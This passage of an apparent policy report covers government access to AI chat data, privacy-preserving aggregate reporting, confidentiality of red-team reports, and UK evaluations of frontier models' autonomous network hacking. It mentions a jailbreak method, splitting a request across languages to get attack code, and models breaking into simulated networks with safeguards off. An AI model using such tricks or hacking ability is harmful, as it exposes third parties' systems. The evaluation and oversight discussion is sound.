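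In this ruling, Corley decided only whether to seal documents in a civil case, and OpenAI had to justify the secrecy. She did not have to decide whether an agency could demand conversations without a warrant, and a company with a fuller argument might persuade another judge. Before the ruling, Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* had argued that the Act probably prevents people in civil lawsuits from subpoenaing chats from the AI company.

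If other courts decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, the biggest change would be to voluntary sharing. The Fourth Amendment might still require a warrant when the government demands conversations, but it generally does not stop a private company from offering them. A developer could then send officials a customer's conversations without a judge's approval, limited mainly by its own privacy policy and by state and foreign law. Pervaiz (2026) notes that the Act's definitions also shape Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows surveillance of foreigners abroad, and the CLOUD Act, which lets American authorities demand data that American companies store in other countries.

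### Searches that start from a prompt

Police traditionally start with a suspect and look for evidence, but in a reverse search they start with a fact, such as a place or a search term, and ask a company who matches it. The ChatGPT warrant was a reverse search that started with an unusually precise fact.

The warrant in *Chatrie* was less precise. Google first supplied location data, without names, for 19 devices near the credit union. Officers then asked for more data and account information on all 19, and cut the list to nine only because Google insisted, according to WilmerHale. Google then identified three users. The Supreme Court left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid. Two justices would have found it unreasonable because it let officers choose whom to examine more closely without returning to a judge. A federal appeals court had gone further in another case in 2024,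 comparing a geofence warrant (one that covers every phone in an area) to the "general" warrants that the Constitution prohibits.

A broad prompt search could have the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose investigators want every ChatGPT account that asked in the past month how to make a certain virus spread more easily. In late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million users. If one in 100,000 had asked something similar, the search would return

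800,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 8,000 accounts.

If ten of the 8,000 belonged to people planning harm, the other 7,990 would belong to students, novelists, worried parents and others with innocent reasons for asking. Investigators would have to read a lot of private material to tell them apart, and could still miss a careful attacker who had worded the question differently.

OpenAI requires police to "unambiguously identify" the accounts they want, which seems to rule out such a search. But a company that can find one account from a prompt can probably find 8,000, and a court might order it to. OpenAI received only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, but Google's experience suggests that demand for these searches would grow quickly. Pfefferkorn writes that after Google began to comply with geofence warrants, they rose to more than a quarter of all the warrants it received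 in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer answer them.

AI developers could follow Google's example by deleting conversations sooner or encrypting them so that staff cannot search them, but slow hacking and distillation campaigns would then be harder to detect. Abdalla (2026), in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that companies and civil society groups that discussed this trade-off found no simple way to avoid it.

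### European data protection and foreign demands

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including account names and conversations about an illness. A company needs a legal basis for each use of the data. It may share data to comply with a duty under EU law or the law of a member state, but a duty under American law is not a legal basis. It must also limit the data to what the purpose requires, and may not reuse them for an incompatible purpose unless the law provides for it. Conversations about health, politics, religion or sexuality get extra protection.

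The GDPR does not protect information about companies as such. A German cloud provider could tell a regulator that a certain firm rented 32,000 chips without disclosing personal data, provided it left out the engineers' names and logins. The regulation is therefore a small obstacle to sharing data about compute customers, but a large one to sharing data about model users.

When the European Commission demands information from a developer under the AI Act, EU law requires the developer to answer. But the Commission must also respect data-protection principles, so it should not ask for users' names if it only needs to know how the developer monitors misuse.

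Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a company may treat a foreign court or agency's demand for personal data as binding only if an international agreement supports it, such as a treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases. Without one, the company needs another ground for the transfer, and the most relevant grounds are narrow. For example, an important public interest counts only if EU or member-state law recognises it. A company that breaks the transfer rules can be fined up to 4% of its worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher.

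American and European law can place conflicting obligations on a company. Suppose the FBI demands the conversations of a user in Lyon from an American developer that stores them in Ireland. Under the CLOUD Act, the server's location does not matter if the developer controls the data and the Stored Communications Act covers it, but under the GDPR the demand alone does not justify sending the conversations. The safest response is often to ask the FBI to go through the French or Irish authorities. This protects the user but can take months, which is too long for an agency that wants two weeks' notice of a dangerous model.

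European companies also send large amounts of personal data to the United States for ordinary business, under an arrangement the European Commission approved in 2023. The EU's highest court struck down the two earlier arrangements over American surveillance. If the US government began collecting Europeans' chatbot records in bulk, opponents would have a strong new argument against the current arrangement, and striking it down would disrupt far more than AI companies.

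### How much of this data oversight needs

Privacy advocates object most strongly to officials reading users' conversations with chatbots. People tell chatbots things they would not type into a search engine, and an AI agent may also have access to its user's email, browsing history and passwords, as Abdalla explains. These conversations may also lack the legal privilege that protects talks with a lawyer. In *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York agreed with the government that a defendant's exchanges with a chatbot were not privileged, according to *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*.

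Bulk collection would expose many people who are not suspected of anything. The copyright case that newspapers and authors, not the government, brought against OpenAI gives an idea of the scale. The court ordered the company to hand over 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) called this one of the largest transfers of private personal information that a federal district court had ever ordered. The users who wrote the conversations had no part in the case and no opportunity to object. Removing names helps, but users often mention their employer, town or illness, and a few such details can identify somebody.

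Police may also find new uses for data that an agency collected for oversight. Google users kept location histories to remember places they had visited, and investigators used the same records to find suspects. US agencies face few firm barriers to sharing data they have lawfully obtained. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts sharing between agencies but makes exceptions for "routine" uses and for law enforcement. This matters to people who have asked a chatbot about sensitive subjects, such as an abortion or an expired visa, because other officials may be able to search those records years later.

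Overseeing frontier models rarely requires reading customers' conversations. To find a hidden training run, an agency needs to know the customer's name, its owners and how many chip-hours it used. To investigate distillation, the agency mostly needs account details, payment records and traffic volume. For example, Anthropic's evidence that MiniMax had switched to a new model within 24 hours depended on the number of requests, not their content.

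This reply is convincing for large compute customers, which are nearly always companies. It is weaker for model users, because their account records can be sensitive too. Session times show roughly when a person sleeps, IP addresses suggest where, and a subscription to a chatbot for people with depression is itself private information. Officials also sometimes need to see content. Anthropic could not have worked out what DeepSeek wanted to teach its models without reading the prompts, and officials cannot tell a vaccine researcher from a would-be poisoner by how much each spends. But such cases normally involve a particular account, so officials can take their evidence to a judge. There is therefore little justification for giving an oversight agency routine access to everyone's conversations.

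### Summaries and minimum group sizes

A developer can tell officials how people use its models without showing them any conversations. One example is Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024. An AI model extracts features such as topic and language from each conversation. Software then groups similar conversations, and the model writes a title and short description for each group, with instructions to leave out private details. Clio drops groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. Finally, the model checks the descriptions for anything that could identify a person, and staff see only what remains.

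CAISI might learn from a quarterly report based on such a system that 1,200 accounts had asked for help finding flaws in industrial control software, up from 300 the previous quarter. It could then test how good the model is at that task. Anthropic has also used Clio to find a network of accounts producing spam with similar prompts, a pattern that was hard to see in any single conversation.

A model that summarizes conversations can misrepresent them or include private details, and the method doesn't guarantee that it won't. The developer also chooses the categories, so a regulator interested in sabotage might receive a detailed breakdown of unrelated uses, such as homework and recipes. Software still has to process every conversation, even though no official reads them.

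A minimum group size is easy to apply, but two overlapping queries can be enough to defeat it. Suppose a developer never reports a count for a group of fewer than 50 accounts. An official asks how many accounts in Ohio used a cybersecurity feature last month and learns that there were 60. The official then asks the same question but excludes employees of one small firm, and the answer is 59. Both groups exceed the minimum, yet the official now knows that one account at the firm used the feature. If the firm has a single security engineer, the official can probably guess who it was.

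### Adding noise to the counts

A developer can protect individual accounts when it shares counts by adding a small random number to each count. The best-known version of this method is differential privacy, which puts a mathematical limit on how much any published figure can reveal about one account. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets that limit, and a smaller epsilon means more noise and more privacy.

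Suppose 40 accounts asked for a certain kind of help, and the developer sets ε at 0.5. It draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero, so small errors are the most likely. Adding or removing one account changes the true count by at most 1, so the scale of the noise is

1 ÷ 0.5 = 2,

and its standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8. In about 95% of cases, the published count will be between 34 and 46.

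That is accurate enough to follow a trend. If the true count doubled from 40 to 80 in the next month, the official would see a rise of about 40, and the noise in the difference between the two months would have a standard deviation of only 4. But the official could not tell whether a rise from 40 to 43 was real or due to chance. The noise does not grow with the size of the group, so it would make no practical difference to a count of the 25,000 accounts in the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba.

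The noise hides individuals much better. Imagine an investigator who suspects that one particular account is in the group, thinks the chance is 50%, and somehow knows about the other 39. An exact count would settle the matter, because it would be either 39 or 40. With noise, any published figure is at most e^0.5, or about 1.65, times as likely if the account is in the group as if it is not. The investigator's estimate can therefore rise from 50% to no more than

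1.65 ÷ (1.65 + 1) = 62%.

The true count for the Sherlock Holmes prompt was presumably one. A noisy answer might be 4 or −2, and a search that matched nobody could easily return the same result. Even from an exact count, the Homeland Security agent would have learned only that the account existed. Investigators can use aggregated data to see that something is happening, but they still need a person's records to identify who is behind it.

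The protection also weakens if officials keep asking. If the developer answered the same question 100 times with fresh noise, the average would have a standard deviation of about 0.28, and the investigator could tell 39 from 40 quite reliably. The developer therefore has to set a limit, called a "privacy budget", on the total epsilon across all its answers, and stop answering when officials reach it. Ten answers with an epsilon of 0.5 each add up to an epsilon of 5, which could in the worst case raise the investigator's estimate from 50% to over 99%. An agency that wants weekly figures for years must accept noisier counts, fewer questions or weaker privacy.

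### Questions that run on the company's machines

Officials can also query data without collecting it. An agency writes a query, and the developer or cloud provider runs it on its own computers and returns only the answer. The answer can be a noisy count or, if the law allows, a name. BIS might send a cloud provider a list of 200 companies under sanctions and learn which of them had rented more than a million chip-hours, without learning anything about the provider's other customers.

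This works only for customers the agency can already describe. It also reveals the agency's interests to the company, which is awkward if the list is classified. Private set intersection, the cryptographic method Egan and Heim suggested for comparing cloud customers, could hide the names that do not match.

If the company runs the query itself, the agency has to trust that the query covered all the company's data. The agency could hire an auditor, or open a few test accounts with known patterns of use and check that the answers include them.

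A search can still raise a constitutional question when the data stays on the company's machines. In *Chatrie*, Google searched its own database for the police and first gave them results without names, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not exempt that stage from the Fourth Amendment. A court would probably treat a count across thousands of accounts differently, because it is much less intrusive than a list of individual movements, but no court seems to have ruled on this for chatbots.

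An agency could start with counts that have random noise added and seek a subpoena or warrant only when it had grounds to investigate particular accounts. It might lose evidence by waiting if the developer deletes conversations after 30 days. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while it applies for a court order, and can renew the request once for another 90. The developer would then keep the suspicious accounts' data and could delete everyone else's on schedule. However, a company could contest the preservation request if the Act does not cover chatbots.

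## Trade secrets, leaks and political misuse

Warrants and data-protection rules protect a model's users. Its developer also has secrets, and a red-team report puts many of them in one document. After handing over the report, the developer has to rely on officials to store it safely and use it only for oversight.

### What a red-team report gives away

| Item in the report | Who could use it | Harm from a leak | How long the harm lasts |
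|---|---|---|---|
| A weakness with no fix yet | Anyone who wants to get around a safeguard or attack the affected software | Severe | Until the fix; indefinitely for weapons instructions |
| Abilities of an unreleased model | Rivals and foreign laboratories deciding what to build or distill | Moderate | Months |
| Training scale and methods | Rivals estimating costs; spies estimating a country's lead | Moderate | Months to a few years |
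| Release date | Rivals timing their launches; stock traders | Mostly commercial | Until launch day |

An unfixed weakness is the most dangerous item to leak because using it takes almost no skill or money. A rival who learns that a model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train still needs thousands of chips to match it, but anyone with an account can paste in a prompt that defeats a safeguard. Some weaknesses may be in other companies' products, such as the operating systems and browsers in which Claude Mythos Preview found flaws. A leak of Anthropic's test records in March 2026 could have endangered millions of people who had never used the model.

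Leaked news of an unreleased ability does less damage, partly because companies announce most abilities within months. It would still help someone planning to distill the new model (that is, train their own model on its answers), because they could prepare questions before its release.

Most officials need to know only how serious a weakness is and when the developer expects to fix it. The prompt that exposes it can stay on the developer's computers until a government tester has a reason to try it.

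### How the law would treat an unfixed weakness

Suppose a developer tells CAISI on 1 March 2027 that users can get its newest model to write working attack code by splitting the request across several languages. The developer needs until 20 April to fix this. On 10 March a competitor requests the report under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone ask for federal records. CAISI must answer within 20 working days, by 7 April, before the fix is ready.

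The confidentiality clause of the Defense Production Act does not cover the report in this example, because it applies only to information that the government obtains under section 705, and the developer volunteered its report. Where the clause does apply, it is a strong protection. If a company asks for confidential treatment, officials may not disclose the information unless the president determines that withholding it is contrary to the interest of the national defence. An official who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

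The Trade Secrets Act covers volunteered information too. Federal employees commit a crime if they disclose trade secrets or many other kinds of confidential business information without legal authority. They can be imprisoned for up to a year and must lose their jobs. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that companies cannot sue under the Act, but a developer can ask a court to stop an agency from releasing a document unlawfully. That helps only if the developer learns of the release beforehand. The Act generally does not apply to outside contractors, so CAISI would have to require confidentiality in their contracts.

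FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information from disclosure. A way of tricking a model should count as confidential commercial information, though it is probably not a trade secret, which courts define narrowly in FOIA cases as something closer to a recipe or a manufacturing process. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information counts as confidential at least when a company customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. CAISI could therefore refuse the competitor's request.

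The answer is less certain if CAISI's own testers found the weakness. The exemption covers information "obtained from a person", meaning someone outside the federal government, and CAISI would have produced this finding itself. It could withhold the parts that reveal what the developer supplied, but to withhold the rest it might have to classify the report or rely on another exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" that companies share under it. A browser flaw clearly fits that term, but a trick that gets a model to write attack code may not, because the model's refusal to write it may not count as a security control.

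California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models from the state's public-records law. A weakness found in a developer's own tests would often not be a reportable incident, but it might appear in a summary, which a competitor could not get through a public-records request. State officials may share these reports with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The exemption itself sets no penalty for a leak.

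Article 78 of the EU's AI Act obliges the Commission, national authorities and others who help apply the Act to keep business information confidential. Its rules on handling data also go further than the American laws. Officials may request only what is strictly necessary, must have adequate cybersecurity and must delete the data when they no longer need them. If a Model Report described a weakness, the AI Office could share that information with national authorities, and with regulators outside the EU that have signed a confidentiality arrangement. Each lawful transfer would create another copy to protect.

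Confidentiality laws do not stop hackers. In January 2024 intruders broke into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans and assessments of their vulnerabilities. CISA found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it had to warn the companies of the possibility. The danger grows with the number of agencies that keep a copy. If each of five agencies had an independent 2% chance of a breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be

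1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.10, or about 10%.

### The government as customer and investigator

A government can also misuse the information without leaking it. Agencies buy frontier models, investigate the companies that make them, and answer to politicians who have views on what the models should output.

The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how these roles can conflict. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", and that the administration designated the company a supply-chain risk. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 amid the dispute (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). The NSA's director decides which models count as covered under Executive Order 14409. An official who has read a company's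 test results knows where it is vulnerable when the government negotiates a contract with it. No public evidence shows that anyone has used results in this way, but the published order relies on the government's "appropriate" safeguards to prevent it.

The June restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the clearest case of a government acting against a company because of a reported weakness. A cybersecurity chief executive who had seen the research behind the restriction told Fortune (2026) that the work was not aimed at offensive use.

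In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official also cited a lack of trust created by the company's response to the problem. A developer's unwillingness to repair a dangerous model is a fair reason to act, but general distrust of the company is a much worse one, because a rival with the same weakness and better relations with the White House might have kept its model on sale. The public statements don't show how much each reason influenced the decision.

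Whatever the motive, other developers could conclude that a candid report is risky. They could then run fewer tests or have lawyers remove anything striking from the written results. Pilots were similarly reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them, so NASA has collected their safety reports confidentially since 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Such an arrangement for AI would have to exclude cases of serious harm, and removing names would achieve less because a knowledgeable reader could often guess which of five companies wrote a report.

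Political misuse could be subtler. In July 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that meet the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. Officials who saw unpublished tests of how a model answers questions about immigration or elections could use them to favour one supplier, or hint to a supplier that different answers would help it in the next review. Allen (2026) argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration has already used regulatory power to set companies against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. Allen wrote this for Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that is suing the administration, but the Anthropic dispute makes the concern reasonable.

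### CAISI's line to the White House

CAISI is supposed to provide technical findings that do not depend on who is in power. In November 2026, two former officials said CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story does not identify the office, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI.

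Critics worry that the White House could politicise judgements on anything from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials could change or soften findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. That view has some merit, because a small centre within a standards agency can discover a dangerous ability and still struggle to get a Cabinet secretary to read about it.

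CAISI never had much formal independence. It is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss, so the White House could always have given it orders through Commerce. Direct, informal contact between the White House and CAISI makes such orders harder to trace. If someone at the White House phones a tester and asks them to describe a result as "moderate" instead of "high", there may be no document for Congress or a court to examine later. The White House could keep working closely with CAISI and remove much of this danger by requiring written instructions and letting CAISI's staff record their original conclusion.

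CAISI also has no permanent director to resist pressure. The Associated Press reported that CAISI's director lost the job in April within days of taking it, and that the successor resigned after a few months. In a letter to Commerce on 13 August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the House, cited reports that the White House had ousted both directors, Collin Burns and Chris Falls. The head of CAISI's parent institute is now also CAISI's acting director.

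### The halt to public reports

On 9 June 2026, months before the report about informal supervision, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out the new executive order. The officials included the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the instruction came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing models and working with other agencies.

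Members of both parties objected. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science adviser in a letter published on 30 June (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). Budd wanted CAISI's research published, and he cited its public work comparing Chinese models with American ones and exposing their security flaws. In August, Khanna asked Commerce to justify the halt and the removal of documents about CAISI's testing agreements with companies. The pause was still in effect when the Associated Press published its story in November.

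A short delay is easy to defend when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use. Software researchers commonly give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, and CAISI could do the same. But the halt went much further and also stopped reports on Chinese open-weight models. Those reports reveal no American company's trade secrets, and anyone who has downloaded the models can test them. Stopping the reports mainly deprived American businesses of independent warnings about models they might use.

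### The unpublished framework

The August testing framework is secret for different reasons. People familiar with the 4 August White House meeting cited national security and said the document was still evolving, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026). CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

According to Axios, the framework is supposed to set terms on confidentiality and intellectual property, but these are also secret, so a company outside the process cannot read them before deciding whether to trust them. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* describes such protections as critical for developers who want to keep their models from spreading further, including through public disclosure requests.

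Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told The Daily Signal that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but none "to hide how the program works". Secrecy makes the benchmark harder to game, but knowing which office receives the model, how long the review lasts or how to appeal would not help a developer cheat.

Twenty-eight organisations asked the president on 9 September to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), brought together groups that seldom agree, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might withhold some portions for security reasons, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operating details made public. They also said Congress needs the framework to write a law on the same subject.

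### The lawsuit and the refusal

Protect Democracy requested the framework under FOIA in August and sued four federal offices and departments on 1 September. It objected to a "secret de facto regulatory regime", as quoted in Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. The government soon sent 132 pages. They seem to have revealed very little, judging by the subtitle "Very partly" in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026).

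On 15 September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the text of the framework, terms for joining the government's Gold Eagle programme, documents identifying trusted partners and records on legal authority. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce key documents, despite an agreement it had reached with the group that month.

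The refusal, dated 30 October, covered all 30 records the government had found, 60 pages in total. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), the accompanying index shows that the framework is only seven pages long and dates from 31 July. Another seven pages are a draft executive order from 24 May, the only record the government cited on its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners the government had cleared for early access to a covered model.

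These messages are relevant to the dispute over whether the programme is voluntary. The earliest is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework and one day before OpenAI opened its limited preview of GPT-5.6. Until the index appeared, most of the evidence that officials approved partners came from unnamed sources, but the government has now described such decisions in a lawsuit.

The index also confirms that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, holds customer data. The government argued that releasing the partners' names would reveal confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the office. An exemption meant to protect companies' secrets therefore also hides the government's choices. Officials could publish the number of partners, their industries and their countries without naming any customers. Outsiders could then check whether, for example,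 rural hospitals got access as well as large banks.

The government's other arguments vary in strength. Judges usually defer to officials on classified information, and the letter warned of "grave damage to national security". The claim that the framework reflects internal deliberation is weaker, because FOIA generally does not let agencies withhold final policies as deliberative, and officials had already shown this one to companies. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation made a similar point in August, calling such documents "textbook public records". But the government also claims a privilege for presidential communications, which can cover final documents. It also relied on the 2015 cybersecurity law, an odd fit for a document the government wrote itself. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims in the documents it reviewed.

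### Small firms and antitrust

The coalition warned that a framework known only to the largest companies could help them entrench their position. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that several smaller companies attended the August meeting, so the warning somewhat overstates the exclusion. But a start-up that was not invited still has to guess whether its next model will qualify. Developers of open-weight models have another reason to worry, because officials told the industry they might later extend the framework to those models.

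Even clear rules burden small companies more in proportion to their size. If Commerce's 2024 reporting rule had taken ten times as many hours as the department estimated, a company would have needed nearly two full-time employees to comply. That is about 4% of the staff at a company of 45 people and 0.04% at one of 4,500.

Security requirements would add to this burden. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. It found that compulsory government standards offered the most security but probably imposed the heaviest burden, and that overly strict ones could shut out small firms. It recommends adjusting the requirements to a company's risk and capacity. Size is a poor guide to risk, because a small company's model may be excellent at hacking. Instead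 of relaxing security requirements for small companies, the government could pay for the testing and give them longer deadlines for paperwork unrelated to an immediate danger.

Developers could also fix weaknesses faster by warning one another, since a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. Antitrust law bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Sharing the text of a jailbreak is unlikely to violate that law. The legal risk rises if companies also exchange launch dates, or agree to hold back an ability until all of them have fixed a problem, because at least one of them may have been ready to sell it. Good intentions are a limited defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it could ban competitive bidding because low bids endangered public safety.

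The 2015 cybersecurity law exempts companies from antitrust law when they share threat information to protect computer systems. The exemption would cover sharing a browser flaw found by a model, but not a finding that the model gives expert help with a pathogen. It is also temporary, and Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Companies could avoid much of the legal risk by sending their findings separately to CAISI, which would warn other companies without revealing launch dates or customers. But they would have to trust CAISI to pass on warnings regardless of which company the White House favours.

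### The new Congress

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). The law firm thinks lawmakers will probably ask how CAISI's mission has changed, what evaluations it is doing and how the departures have affected its independence. It also expects lawmakers to ask companies about their pre-release model testing, and possibly about their financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project.

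WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match their legal duties and what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. A company might promise the White House to report every serious jailbreak, then tell a Senate committee that it reports only those it considers significant. Investigators could treat the difference as evidence of a lie, even if both statements were honest. If the company had also advertised the promise to customers, a state attorney general could sue for deception.

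A congressional investigation could also expose the unfixed weakness that the competitor failed to get under FOIA. FOIA's exemptions do not let agencies withhold information from Congress, and the Trade Secrets Act does not apply to members of Congress. Mondaq's *The Midterm Elections Are Coming* warns that Congress can disclose documents that companies give it. A developer could ask a committee to read the report in private until 20 April, when the fix is ready, but would have no legal right to insist.

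## What the data tell a government, and how far they can be trusted

Handing over test results and customer records is worth the risk only if officials can use the information. Most public evidence that they can comes from Britain, because CAISI has stopped publishing its findings, and most of it concerns test results. Account records supported the September advisory on distillation, but there is no public case of officials discovering a secret training run from a cloud provider's records.

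### What officials have done with test results

An official who gives successive models the same test can see when AI suddenly improves. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimated would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking tasks that no model could complete before April 2025.

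Smaller improvements are harder to detect. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a later snapshot of the same model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. That is double the earlier snapshot's rate, but chance would produce a gap this large in more than a third of such comparisons even if the two snapshots were equally good. The later snapshot also finished Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. This is better evidence of progress because every earlier model had failed it.

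Officials can also use results to warn the people who defend networks. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the same day the UK AISI released new results. The NCSC told organisations to take systems off the internet where possible and patch the rest within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC also warned that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

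The most useful part of the warning was the NCSC's forecast that open models would reach similar hacking ability during 2027, based on their lag of four to six months behind the frontier. Counted from the launch of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, that lag would end between mid-March and mid-May. That is enough time to patch software, but probably not to replace a hospital's old equipment.

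This warning came two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra launched and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra did. The NCSC may have warned some operators privately before then, but no such warning is public. General alerts had come earlier, including one in June, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance wrote of AI's effect on hacking that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

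Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Many of the attackers used cheap open models or illegal resellers of access to closed ones, and none of the weaknesses they exploited was new. The NCSC could therefore have given much the same advice without any confidential test results. The results made the advice more urgent and gave defenders some idea of how long they had.

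DSIT and NCSC's *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) describes weekly hackathons in which staff from several British agencies used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws. This required access to the models themselves rather than reports about them. The two organisations also cautioned that a high benchmark score does not necessarily mean a model can find and fix real flaws.

In the one documented case of officials using what they had learned about a model to narrow its release, the White House saw what GPT-5.6 could do and asked OpenAI to start with a small group of partners. No British test result is publicly known to have delayed a launch. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would let the federal government block models. To use that power, officials would need results that could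 survive a legal challenge, which is a higher standard than persuading a company to wait.

Forecasting has gone less well. The UK AISI estimates how long a hacking task, measured by the time a human expert needs, a model can complete with 80% reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the figure to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Over a year, the two estimates imply growth of

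2^(12 ÷ 8) ≈ 2.8 times and 2^(12 ÷ 4.7) ≈ 5.9 times.

The forecast for annual growth had therefore doubled in three months, and newer models then beat the revised forecast too. An agency can still plan with forecasts that are consistently too low, provided it prepares for faster progress than they imply. But it should not rely much on the later years of threat projections such as NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which runs to 2028.

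The remaining use is to check a developer's claims about its own model. The best public example is the British test of OpenAI's Astra models.

### The British network attack test of December 2026

The UK AISI built Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, to test whether a model could break into a well-designed company network that nobody had deliberately weakened. The network belongs to a fictional firm doing sensitive commercial research. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the testers left no route for the model to find, although they had left one in The Last Ones. Specialists worked out in advance how an attacker might proceed and reviewed the security design.

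The work took five months. The security firm SpecterOps helped build the network and the NCSC reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

The UK AISI then tested three OpenAI models. Each had to plan an attack, carry out many connected steps and recover from its mistakes without human help.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
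|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run with GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in the testers' infrastructure. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Building a network and breaking into it are different jobs, so those five hours aren't comparable with the five months of construction, though some news stories compared them. Nobody has published how long a human team would need to break in.

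Both Astra models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. The testers had never seen models do this in their simulated networks.

The test conditions limit what the result means for real companies. The UK AISI switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block help with hacking, so an ordinary customer could not simply repeat the attack. The network had automated security controls but no security team watching it, so the test can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once defenders responded. Zero Energy is smaller than most company networks and has no cloud systems or real users, which gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search.

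A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than the testers intended. The models still had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after first breaking into the network. The result is good evidence that the models can take over a network from inside, but weaker evidence that they can get in from outside. The UK AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

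KBY Technologies quotes the NCSC's warning that the results "should not be read as proof" that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that do not meet basic government security standards. Such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only organisations that respond quickly.

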